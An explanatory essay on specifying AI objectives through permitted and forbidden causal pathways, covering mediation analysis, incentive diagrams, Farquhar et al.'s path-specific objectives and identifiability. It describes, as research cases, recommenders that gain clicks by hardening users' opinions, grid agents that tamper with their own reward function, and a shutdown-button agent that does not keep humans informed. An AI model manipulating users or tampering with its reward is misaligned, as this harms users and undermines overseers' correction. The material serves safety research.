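# Limits on specifying AI objectives as permitted and forbidden causal pathways

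## Effects, routes and counterfactuals: the background

A recommender system is a program that chooses which articles, videos or posts each user sees. Developers commonly train these programs to get clicks. A program can do this by learning what its users like and showing it to them, or by changing their opinions. People with hardened opinions click more predictably, so a program that hardens opinions will get extra clicks without serving anyone better. A designer may want to reward clicks gained through good service but not clicks gained by altering opinions.

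Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) discuss this case in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They explain that the obvious fix, adding a penalty for bad changes of opinion to the reward, is hard because somebody would have to specify which preferences users ought to have. They propose to leave that question alone and count only the reward an action produces through causal routes that don't pass through users' preferences. These routes are the permitted pathways, and the routes the objective should ignore are the forbidden pathways.

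The theory of such quantities comes from mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Weinberger discusses its best-known puzzle in *Path-Specific Effects*. A birth-control pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, a trial would find no overall effect, even though the pill was acting on its users in both ways. Describing such a case requires path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a change of action travels only along chosen routes, while all other routes carry what the default action would have produced. The default action is the reference action, such as not taking the pill.

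### A recommender with two feeds

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own random noise. The smallest one that fits the recommender has three variables. A is the feed, 0 for a plain feed (the default action) and 1 for a tailored one. M is the user's opinion on some political question, 0 for moderate and 1 for hard-line. Y is the user's clicks in a month. Arrows run from causes to effects:

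```
A (feed) ───────────────► Y (clicks)
    │                     ▲
    └────► M (opinion) ───┘

M = f_M(A, U_M)
Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)
```

The noise terms U_M and U_Y stand for everything else about a user that affects opinion and clicking. With their values fixed, the equations describe one particular person. M is a mediator, a variable that lies on a route from the action to the outcome. In this example, the direct route A → Y is permitted, since a tailored feed contains better-chosen articles, while the route A → M → Y is forbidden.

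An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Setting A to 1 by intervention is different from looking up the people who already have the tailored feed, since they may have sought it out because they read a lot. A potential outcome is the value a variable would take if another variable were set to a given value. For example, M(0) is the opinion a user would hold with the plain feed, Y(1) is the user's clicks with the tailored feed, and Y(1, m) is the clicks with the tailored feed and the opinion set to m. When only the feed is set, the opinion follows from its own equation, so Y(1) equals Y(1, M(1)). The total effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over users.

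Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take 100 users. Twenty are hard-line whichever feed they get, forty are moderate whichever feed they get, and forty are moderate with the plain feed but turn hard-line with the tailored one. Average clicks depend on the feed and the opinion, and are otherwise the same for all three groups:

| | Moderate opinion | Hard-line opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feed | 10 | 20 |
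| Tailored feed | 15 | 40 |

With the plain feed, 80 users click 10 times and 20 users click 20 times, an average of 12. With the tailored feed, 40 users click 15 times and 60 click 40 times, an average of 30. The total effect is 18 clicks per user, and an agent trained on clicks is rewarded for all 18. This total does not separate the clicks gained through the permitted pathway from the rest.

### Controlled and natural effects

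One answer is to hold everybody's opinion at the same value m and then switch the feed. That gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

In the feed example it is 5 clicks if everybody is moderate and 20 if everybody is hard-line. Neither figure describes the actual users, who differ from one another. The natural direct effect leaves each user with the opinion that he or she would have held under the default action:

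NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Eighty users now click 15 times and twenty click 40 times, an average of 20, so the natural direct effect is 20 − 12 = 8. Its counterpart is the natural indirect effect, which keeps the plain feed but gives each user the opinion that the tailored feed would have produced:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

That comes to 16 − 12 = 4. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no variable in the model can be held constant to block the direct arrow from A to Y.

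In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a patient for whom controlled and natural effects differ. The patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, because the drug causes headaches, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. If aspirin is held at the level the patient would take untreated, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The drug does work if aspirin is held at some positive dose, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive. If aspirin alone cures nobody, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though treatment cures the patient.

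Whether the controlled or the natural effect is the right one to use depends on the plan. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled effect. A manufacturer who hopes to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural effect, because patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for their other headaches. The manufacturer's plan disables one causal link and leaves the rest of the system to run as before; as Pearl notes, it does not set any variable to a fixed value. The designer of the recommender is in the same position, wanting the score to use the opinions users would have had anyway, rather than to give all users the same opinion.

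The patient who is cured even though both natural effects are zero also shows that natural effects should not be read as shares of the total effect. In the feed example, the natural direct effect is 8 clicks and the natural indirect effect is 4, but the total effect is 18. The other 6 clicks come from the interaction between the feed and the opinion. Turning hard-line adds 10 clicks with the plain feed and 25 with the tailored one, and 40 per cent of users turn, so the interaction adds 0.4 × (25 − 10) = 6. The total effect exactly equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch, from tailored back to plain, which here is 8 − (−10) = 18.

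The simple sum holds only in special cases, such as linear models. If M = αA + U_M and Y = βA + γM + U_Y, then the direct effect is β at every value of the mediator, the indirect effect is αγ, and the two add up to the total effect. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, most mediation research before the 1990s used linear models, so researchers had little occasion to notice that "the direct effect" could mean several things.

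The choice of default matters for the same reason. If we start with the tailored feed and remove it while keeping opinions as that feed made them, average clicks fall from 30 to 16, a loss of 14. Both 8 and 14 are direct effects of the same feed on the same people. Weinberger therefore suggests reading a path-specific effect as how a route would transmit a particular change if no other route transmitted it. The effect is undefined until someone specifies the action from which the change begins.

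### Pearl's definition for any set of routes

Real systems have more than one mediator, and the forbidden pathway may share arrows with a permitted one. Pearl's 2001 paper covers this general case by switching off arrows instead of variables.

1. Draw the causal graph and choose the arrows that may carry the change. Together they form a subgraph, g.
2. For each variable, sort its direct causes into those whose arrow to it is in g and those whose arrow is cut.
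3. Rewrite the variable's equation. Along a kept arrow it receives whatever value now arrives. Along a cut arrow it receives the value that the cause would have had, for the same person, under the default action.
4. In this altered model, compute the total effect of moving from the default action to the new one.

In symbols, step 3 replaces each function f(pa, u) with f(pa(g), pa\*(ḡ), u). Here pa(g) are the causes whose arrows are kept, pa\*(ḡ) are the values that the causes with cut arrows take under the default action, and u is the person's noise, which stays the same.

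If we cut the arrow A → M in the feed example, the equation for opinion always uses A = 0. Users keep the opinion M(0), clicks under the tailored feed become Y(1, M(0)), and the effect is 8, which is again the natural direct effect. Cutting A → Y instead gives the natural indirect effect of 4.

Pearl illustrates the definition with a graph in which the older device of holding variables constant fails. Translated to a recommender, the feed A affects reading time S, the feed and reading time both affect opinion M, and reading time and opinion both affect clicks Y:

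S = f_S(A, U_S), M = f_M(S, A, U_M), Y = f_Y(S, M, U_Y)

Suppose an investigator wants only the effect along A → S → M → Y, the clicks that come about because the feed keeps people reading and the reading changes their minds. Neither S nor M can stay constant, since both have to move for this route to carry anything. The arrows to cut are A → M and S → Y. In the altered model the opinion equation receives the new reading time but the default feed, and the click equation receives the new opinion but the default reading time. The effect for one user is

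f_Y(S(0), f_M(S(1), 0, U_M), U_Y) − Y(0)

Reading time appears here with two different values, S(0) and S(1), as if the same person had read for both a short time and a long time in the same month. A variable in this position was later called a "recanting witness". Pearl had already observed that it makes this effect impossible to identify even when all the noise terms are independent, but he left open which path-specific effects can be identified.

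Even the simpler expression Y(1, M(0)) is a nested counterfactual, a potential outcome in which one variable is set to the value it would have had under a different action. It supposes that the user has the tailored feed, but sets M to the value it would have had if the same user had the plain one. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) gives an example from a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. A natural direct effect there involves the depressive symptoms people would have had if they had been invited to the workshops but had the employment status that would have followed from receiving the booklet. Nobody in the trial was in that situation except people whose employment would have been the same either way, and the data do not identify them.

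### Defining, computing and enforcing

Three questions about a pathway-restricted objective are easy to confuse: whether the quantity is defined, whether anyone can compute it from data, and whether training can make an agent obey the objective.

Defining an effect is the least demanding step. Given a structural causal model, a chosen set of arrows and a default action, Pearl's construction gives a number for every user, whether or not any study could discover it. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, insists on settling the definition before discussing measurement, because "definitions apply to symbolic models, not to human biology." A designer is more likely to have difficulty with the inputs, if it is unclear which arrows belong in the graph or what the default action is.

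Whether an effect can be computed depends on whether it is identifiable, meaning that the stated assumptions and a stated kind of data determine it uniquely. An experiment that assigns feeds at random identifies the total effect. One that could also assign opinions at random (hard to imagine, but well defined) would identify the controlled direct effect, but even this would not identify the natural direct effect. In a variant of the feed example, the twenty users who were always hard-line click 60 times with the tailored feed and the forty converts click 30 times, so the sixty hard-liners still average 40. If the other forty users would also click 40 times were they made hard-line, every average that either experiment could measure is unchanged. But the natural direct effect rises from 8 to 12, because the users who keep a hard-line opinion under M(0) are now the heavy clickers.

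An added assumption can close the gap. If the noise terms are independent of one another and feeds are assigned at random, then Pearl shows that

NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | A=1, M=m) − E(Y | A=0, M=m)] · P(M=m | A=0)

which weights the two controlled effects by how common each opinion is under the plain feed: 5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 8. Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The independence that rules out the answer 12 is not.

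This problem was known before the effects were called "natural". The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992) proved in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also introduced the "pure" direct effect, which Pearl later adopted and renamed, as *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) recounts. By Pearl's account, the 1992 result put researchers off natural effects for nine years, during which the field regarded them as having no empirical content.

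Whether an agent can be made to obey is a separate question. Here the designer has an advantage over the epidemiologist, who wants to know the size of the effect. The designer mainly wants an agent that gains nothing by changing opinions, and for that it may be enough to score the agent with opinions filled in by a rule that its actions cannot influence. Farquhar and colleagues train agents on path-specific objectives in this way, and argue that this removes the incentive to control opinions even when the filled-in values are poor estimates of M(0). The agent may still change opinions as a side effect of recommending well.

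## How an agent is trained to ignore a route

Before training, a designer wants to know which variables a given reward gives the agent an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximises; and structure nodes, which cover everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it acts. All other arrows show causal influence.

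The diagram represents a structural causal model with independent noise terms. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In the feed example, the feed A is the decision, the clicks Y are the utility, and the opinion M is a structure node.

### Which variables it pays to influence

A variable can be useful to control and yet out of reach. A chess program would profit from its opponent's immediate resignation, to take a case from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, but it has no move that brings the resignation about. The instrumental control incentive covers only variables that are both useful and within reach. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative action d gives

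E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility under the same policy, but with X taking the value it would have had under d.

The optimal policy in the feed example is to show every user the tailored feed, which earns 30 clicks per user. If users keep that feed but hold the opinions M(0) that they would have had with the plain feed, clicks fall to 20 per user. Because these values differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The difference of 10 clicks is the size of the natural indirect effect of switching from the tailored feed back to the plain one.

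The diagram alone is often enough to check for an incentive, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X, so X(d) = X, or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal. Conversely, if the diagram has such a path, each variable along it can be set to copy the one before, with everything else set to zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, and holding X at the value it takes under decision 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

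A missing path therefore rules out the incentive in every model that fits the diagram, while a path shows only that at least one such model has it. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is. It also requires the modeller to have drawn all the arrows. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* describes a diagram that omits a real arrow from X to the utility, so the test misses the incentive on X.

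When there are several decisions, the incentives at one depend on what happens at the others. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a lock that opens on the digits 9 and 9. The second digit is worth controlling only if the first one was right. The graphical test can still rule incentives out. If we treat all the other decisions as chance events and find no path, there is no incentive under any policy for those decisions. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to an agent that optimises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and concludes that the agent has no incentive to control states further in the future.

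Carey also proves that the same test applies to intent, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse policy would have served it just as well had that influence been guaranteed anyway. So if the designer can remove the path, the agent will have no incentive to change opinions and, in this sense, no intention to.

### Delicate parts of the environment

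The path from feed to opinion to clicks exists in the world, and the designer cannot remove it there. What the designer can change is the objective. Farquhar and colleagues recommend doing so for what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate influence). They list five reasons why a state may be subtle:

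- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political opinions are the obvious case.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program may also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
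- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move a market price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may choose to keep the state out of the reward so that different agents have separate roles, much as judges may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough, because the reward function in the feed example has no term for opinion and still rewards making people hard-line.

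Removing the incentive helps only if the state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also draw on computer security, where making people type a confirmation before they delete their files prevents accidents but won't stop an attacker, while a secret password guards against both. Their method is for states that, like the files with the typed confirmation, are protected against accidents but not attacks. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be like this, since most people can think for themselves amid influences from many directions.

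### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They split the state at each time t into a delicate part, Z_t, and a robust part, S_t, which is everything the agent may freely influence. For a recommender, Z could be the users' preferences and S the set of active users. The next values of both parts depend on S_t, Z_t and the action A_t, and rewards can depend on all of them.

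An action can change the delicate state Z directly, or it can change S, which then changes Z a step later. For example, a feed that merely brings people back more often will expose them to more of its articles next month, and those articles may alter their preferences. An objective that blocked only the direct route would leave the indirect one open.

To define a path-specific objective for an action, the designer supplies a set of arrows that may carry the action's influence, a default action ā, and a policy π for the agent's later actions. Fixing the later policy reduces a problem with many decisions to one with a single decision. The objective is then the path-specific effect, in Pearl's sense, on total reward of switching from ā to the action a along the chosen arrows. For the delicate state Z, the designer cuts every arrow into Z from present or later actions and robust states.

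According to Proposition 1 of the paper, this objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive on any part of Z. The proposition also says that, apart from a constant, the objective equals

U(π, a, Z(ā))

This is the total reward when the agent takes action a and then follows π, while the delicate state at every step has the value it would have had under ā.

1. After the cuts, the only arrows left into later values of Z come from earlier values of Z. No directed path leads from the action to Z, so by the graphical test there is no incentive on Z in the altered model.
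2. Along the cut arrows, the equation for the next delicate state receives the default action and the default robust state, with the same noise as before, so it returns its value under ā. The same argument applies at each later step.
3. Everything else responds normally, both to the new action and to the substituted delicate states. The total reward in the altered model is therefore U(π, a, Z(ā)).
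4. The path-specific effect is this quantity minus the total reward under ā. The subtracted term does not depend on a, so the same action maximises both.
5. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is thus optimal for ordinary reward in the altered one. Its incentives are those of the altered diagram, which has no path to Z.

Suppose we add a third feed to the example, made up of inflammatory articles that turn every user hard-line. A moderate user would click on it 10 times a month and a hard-line user 45 times. An agent trained on clicks will choose this feed because it gets 45 clicks per user, while the tailored feed gets only 30. The path-specific objective instead scores each feed using the opinions users would have under the plain feed, with 80 moderate users and 20 hard-line ones. The inflammatory feed then scores 17 and the tailored feed 20,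 so the agent chooses the tailored feed, since the inflammatory feed's advantage came only from changing users' opinions.

### Filling in the delicate state

During training, something has to stand in for Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues propose three recipes, or baselines.

| Baseline | Value filled in for Z | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The value that would result if a trusted policy acted from now on | A simulation of the whole system, good enough to run that policy in |
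| State baseline | A forecast from a rule about how Z changes by itself | Knowledge of how Z normally develops |
| Fixed state | The value Z has when the agent acts | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled of these and the others as heuristics for when no adequate simulation exists. The choice is part of the specification, because different baselines can favour different actions. Whichever baseline the trainer uses, the filled-in value must not depend on anything downstream of the action. If the trainer fills in the values that the agent's own behaviour produces, the result is the ordinary objective, with the same incentive. The baseline also has to be independent of the policy the agent is currently learning, or the usual proofs that training converges will not apply.

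None of these methods is sure to give the true Z(ā), and once effects extend over more than one time step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions. The incentive to control Z still disappears, because the proof requires only that the action cannot change the filled-in value, whether or not that value is accurate. If a trainer fills in completely wrong opinions, the estimate of the path-specific effect will be wrong, but the objective will still give the agent no reward for changing anyone's opinion.

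Bad estimates can still do harm. In the example with three feeds, let q be the trainer's estimate of the share of users who would be hard-line under the plain feed. The tailored feed then scores 15 + 25q and the inflammatory feed 10 + 35q, so the inflammatory feed scores higher whenever q is above one half. A trainer who wrongly set q to 0.6 would score the inflammatory feed at 31 and the tailored one at 30. The agent would then pick the inflammatory feed and turn every user hard-line, even though the objective gives it no reward for doing so.

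Enforcement also requires that the trainer can compute the reward with the substituted Z. This is easy if Z is software, such as the program that computes the reward, because the trainer can keep an old copy and run it on new states. It is much harder if the reward comes from people, because users click with the opinions they actually have, and nobody can observe the clicks they would have made with other opinions. Carey acknowledges this difficulty and cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2022), who infer such hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour over long interactions, under assumptions about how preferences work.

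Over several steps, the robust state also has to respond to the substituted Z, so the trainer must predict, for instance, which users would have stayed active if their opinions had not changed. The trainer does not need this prediction if Z cannot influence S. The trainer also has to observe the delicate state at least in part, which is difficult for beliefs, and decide where the delicate state ends and the robust state begins. Farquhar and colleagues list all of these requirements among the limits of their method, and they call the decision about what is delicate an ethical one.

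### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several researchers had already designed agents that ignore a route, mostly without describing them in terms of path-specific effects. The earliest general version is a forum post by Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. Let B be the channel to ignore and C the outcome, and let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions. Taylor defines

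v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

where "do" marks a value set by intervention. One action, A, determines the channel, while another, A′, determines everything else. The agent's behaviour d is optimal if no d′ has a higher v_d(d′) than d itself. The default here is the agent's own behaviour, so the solution has to be consistent with itself. Taylor shows that a solution always exists, although it may involve choosing at random.

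Taylor illustrates the rule with a shutdown button. The agent can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which a human presses the button), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first and 0 for the other two actions. No single action is consistent. An agent that always shuts down leaves the button unpressed, but it would do better to make paperclips if the button were held unpressed. An agent that always makes 10 paperclips causes a human to press the button, but it would do better to shut down at once if the button were held pressed.

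The only solution is to do each of these half the time. The agent then gives itself an expected score of 5, but its actual utility is always 0, because it makes paperclips exactly when that leads to a shutdown order and shuts down when nobody has asked it to. A fixed default would remove the circularity but not the gap between expected score and actual utility. If the default were "unpressed", the agent would make 10 paperclips, and the human would press the button. Carey, who treats Taylor's method as a kind of path-specific objective, says that it makes agents prepare for every instruction they might receive but gives them no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

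*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply on the same forum, proposes using a separate, fixed distribution of actions to fill in the channel, which is close to a policy baseline. Commenters raised two problems. First, if the fixed distribution consists of random actions that would never cause anyone to press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and will not check. Second, the formula conditions on the state of the button instead of setting it by intervention, so an agent could exploit it by entering a lottery and arranging for the button to be pressed whenever it loses. Given that the button is unpressed, the agent has certainly won. Taylor's formula avoids this because an intervention on the button carries no information about the lottery.

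Other proposals concern reward tampering, where the delicate state is the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the reward function by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

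One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent judges all future states by the reward function in force when it acts. This is a fixed-state baseline, but whether it removes the incentive depends on how the agent plans. If the agent expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function is then in force, that function still matters to it, because a route runs from its present action through the future reward function to its later actions. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its later actions will also serve the present reward function, that route is gone. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

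Another remedy, a policy baseline, has the agent optimise the reward function that the user would have installed if a safe policy had been acting. If the safe policy on the grid is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would have rewarded diamonds, so it pursues diamonds. The agent still has a weaker incentive to find out what the user would have installed. Everitt and colleagues consider this mostly desirable, but an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get the information. Their results also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it does not affect the environment. If other agents can see the reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

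For recommenders, Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of users' preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the agent for the clicks that this model predicts. The agent's posts can still change what users think, but not what the model predicts, so this is another fixed-state baseline. It works only if the model predicts what users with their original opinions would click on. A model trained on long browsing sessions could learn the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

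### Side effects

All these designs need the delicate state to be stable, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues say the earlier work had not acknowledged. The feed example shows why this matters. If only the plain and tailored feeds are available, an agent trained on the path-specific objective picks the tailored feed, which scores 20 against the plain feed's 12, because the objective removes the reward for conversions but does not penalize them. The tailored feed then turns forty users in a hundred hard-line, just as it would if an agent trained on clicks had chosen it.

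In a chapter written with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, Carey introduces the impact incentive to describe such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy can move the variable, for any reason, more than some threshold away from its value under the baseline. The graphical test therefore includes more cases than the test for instrumental control. Both the variable and some utility must be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not be on a path from the decision to the utility. For a recommender rewarded for hypothetical clicks, the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions but allows an impact incentive, because the recommender's posts still affect both those opinions and its score.

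Stability is also hard to establish. A single bad outcome from natural behaviour refutes it, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove it in general and call it an empirical matter of degree. It may also fail systematically. Suppose the content that users find most interesting, given their present views, also radicalises them. An agent that serves interesting content will then reliably radicalise its users, even though it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues connect this with *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post by Armstrong and Gorman, and suggest that the danger arises where the delicate state and the reward carry information about each other.

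Whether an influence counts as a side effect can depend on how we draw the diagram. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a program learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we label the reward as the utility, the program has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. Labelling the estimate as the utility instead removes the path, so the influence on the future becomes a side effect. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both diagrams, so how much reassurance a missing path gives depends on what we labelled as the decision and the utility.

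A designer who cannot accept side effects may prefer an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for moving the delicate state away from a baseline value. The penalty makes the delicate state part of the agent's utility, so the agent acquires an instrumental control incentive on it and will work to keep it near the baseline. Whether this is desirable depends on the case. Carey recommends a path-specific objective where the worry is manipulation and the designer is content for users to discover new interests by themselves. If the worry is that other people's posts are drawing users into extremism, the designer may want a recommender that actively works against this, and an impact measure gives the agent an incentive to do so.

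An impact measure that compares each user's opinion with the one they would have held under the baseline policy relies on unobservable counterfactuals, as a path-specific objective does. The designer can instead penalise the difference between the overall distributions of opinion under the agent's policy and the baseline. An ordinary experiment can measure both distributions without establishing what the same person would have thought under each policy.

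## When a path-specific effect cannot be computed from any experiment

Some path-specific objectives do not depend on what the same person would have done under two different policies, and these can be computed from ordinary experiments. Pearl's 2001 paper left open how to recognise them. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a test that needs only the causal graph and a list of the cut arrows. The test assumes that the investigator knows the result of every possible experiment, including those that set any combination of intermediate variables to any values. If an effect fails the test, larger samples and more experiments of this kind will therefore not make it computable.

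### Antibiotics and painkillers

Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia can take antibiotics, and patients with headaches can take painkillers. AZT therefore affects survival by four routes:

```
AZT ──► survival
AZT ──► pneumonia ──► survival
AZT ──► pneumonia ──► antibiotics ──► survival
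AZT ──► headaches ──► painkillers ──► survival
```

Suppose an investigator suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly. The investigator could ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use were the same as it would have been without AZT, and compare the answer with the total effect. In Pearl's construction, this means cutting the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Asking the same question about painkillers means cutting the arrow from painkillers to survival. Experiments can answer the question about painkillers but not the one about antibiotics.

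For painkillers, the altered model gives each patient the headaches that he or she would have had without AZT and lets everything else respond to the drug. The share of patients who survive is then

Σₕ P(survival; AZT given, headaches set to h) · P(headaches = h; AZT withheld)

Each factor is the result of one experiment.

The calculation for antibiotics uses pneumonia twice. Pneumonia's direct effect on survival depends on whether the patient gets it with AZT, while the antibiotics depend on whether the same patient would have had it without AZT. So the answer depends on how many patients would get pneumonia in both cases, in only one, or in neither. A trial can measure how common pneumonia is with AZT and without it, but not how many patients fall into each of these groups, because no one can be observed both taking the drug and going without it.

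### The recanting witness criterion

Avin and colleagues use two rules to find such problems. Each rule changes which arrows are cut but leaves the effect unchanged.

- **Moving a cut.** If all the arrows out of a variable are cut, restore them and cut all the arrows into it instead. The variable now takes its default value and passes that value on, which is what the cut arrows carried anyway.
- **Deleting a cut.** If every route from the action through a cut arrow already has another cut further upstream, restore the downstream arrow. The variable it starts from already has its default value, so the extra cut does nothing.

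In the painkiller question, the moving rule shifts the cut from painkillers → survival to headaches → painkillers, and then to AZT → headaches. In the antibiotics question, it shifts the cut to pneumonia → antibiotics and stops there, because pneumonia also has an uncut arrow to survival. Pneumonia must therefore take its default value along one arrow and its value under AZT along the other.

A variable in this position is a recanting witness. More exactly, a variable R, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if

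- a path without cuts leads from the action to R,
- a path without cuts leads from R to the outcome, and
- another path from R to the outcome contains a cut.

The name compares R to a witness who changes his story, because R has the value that follows from the new action for one route and the value that follows from the default for the other.

If the graph contains a recanting witness, no collection of experiments determines the path-specific effect. If it contains none, and no hidden variable affects two or more of its variables, experiments do determine the effect. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) later extended the criterion in these two theorems to graphs with hidden common causes and to several actions over time.

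*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that a recanting witness prevents identification even in the independent-errors model, where all the noise terms are mutually independent, and in every weaker model.

### Only the first arrows can be cut

Without a recanting witness, the two rules always move the cuts back to arrows that start at the action. To see why, suppose we apply the rules until neither changes anything, and a cut arrow still starts at some other variable R.

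1. The deleting rule does not apply, so some path without cuts leads from the action to R.
2. The moving rule does not apply to R, so R has at least one uncut arrow as well.
3. The moving rule does not apply to the variable at the end of that arrow either, so it too has an uncut arrow, and so on until the path reaches the outcome.
4. R therefore has one open path and one cut path to the outcome, which makes it a recanting witness.

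Every identifiable path-specific effect is specified by choosing, for each variable the action directly affects, whether that variable responds to the new action or to the default. The natural direct and indirect effects are two such choices. Steen and Vansteelandt's general formula is the ordinary formula for predicting the result of an intervention, except that each arrow leaving the action may have its own action value. If there are no hidden common causes, every factor in the formula can be estimated from observational data.

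In the AZT graph, there are sixteen ways to sort the four routes into permitted and forbidden. Eight of these are identifiable, one for each choice of which of the three arrows leaving AZT to cut. The other eight permit one of the routes through pneumonia and forbid the other.

A recanting witness is easy to miss if the diagram leaves it out. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that the workshops in the job-search trial may have raised people's confidence, and that confidence may have affected both their chances of finding work and their mental health. The natural effects through employment would then not be identifiable, although they would appear to be in a diagram with only the workshops, employment and mental health. Likewise, if the recommender's feed changes how long people read, and reading time affects both opinions and clicks, the formula that gave a natural direct effect of 8 clicks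 is no longer justified.

Experiments can still give some information about a path-specific effect that they can't determine. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyzes a graph in which the action affects an intermediate variable, which affects the outcome both directly and through a mediator. Experiments can't determine the effect along either of these routes separately, but they do determine the sum of the two, which is the whole effect that passes through the intermediate variable.

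### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove the negative theorem by constructing two models that agree in every experiment and disagree about the path-specific effect. Their construction translates into a smaller version of the feed example, with new numbers and one more variable:

```
A (feed) ──► S (engagement) ───────────────────────► Y (click)
                  │                                  ▲
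                  └────► V (opinion change) ─────────┘
```

All the variables are 0 or 1. S is 1 if the feed engages the user, V is 1 if the user's opinion changes, and Y is 1 if the user clicks. The user's opinion changes exactly when the feed engages them, so V = S. The user clicks unless S, V and the toss of a fair coin are all 0. The route through V is forbidden, and feed 0 is the default.

There are three equally common types of user. The two models differ only in how these types respond to the feeds:

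| User type | Model 1: S with feed 0 | Model 1: S with feed 1 | Model 2: S with feed 0 | Model 2: S with feed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, feed 0 engages two thirds of users and feed 1 engages one third. An experiment that assigns feeds at random therefore gives the same results whichever model is true. Experiments that also set engagement or opinion cannot distinguish the models either, because the equations for V and Y are the same in both.

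To score feed 1, the path-specific objective assigns each user the engagement S(1) but the opinion change that would have followed from S(0). The user then fails to click only if S(0), S(1) and the coin are all 0.

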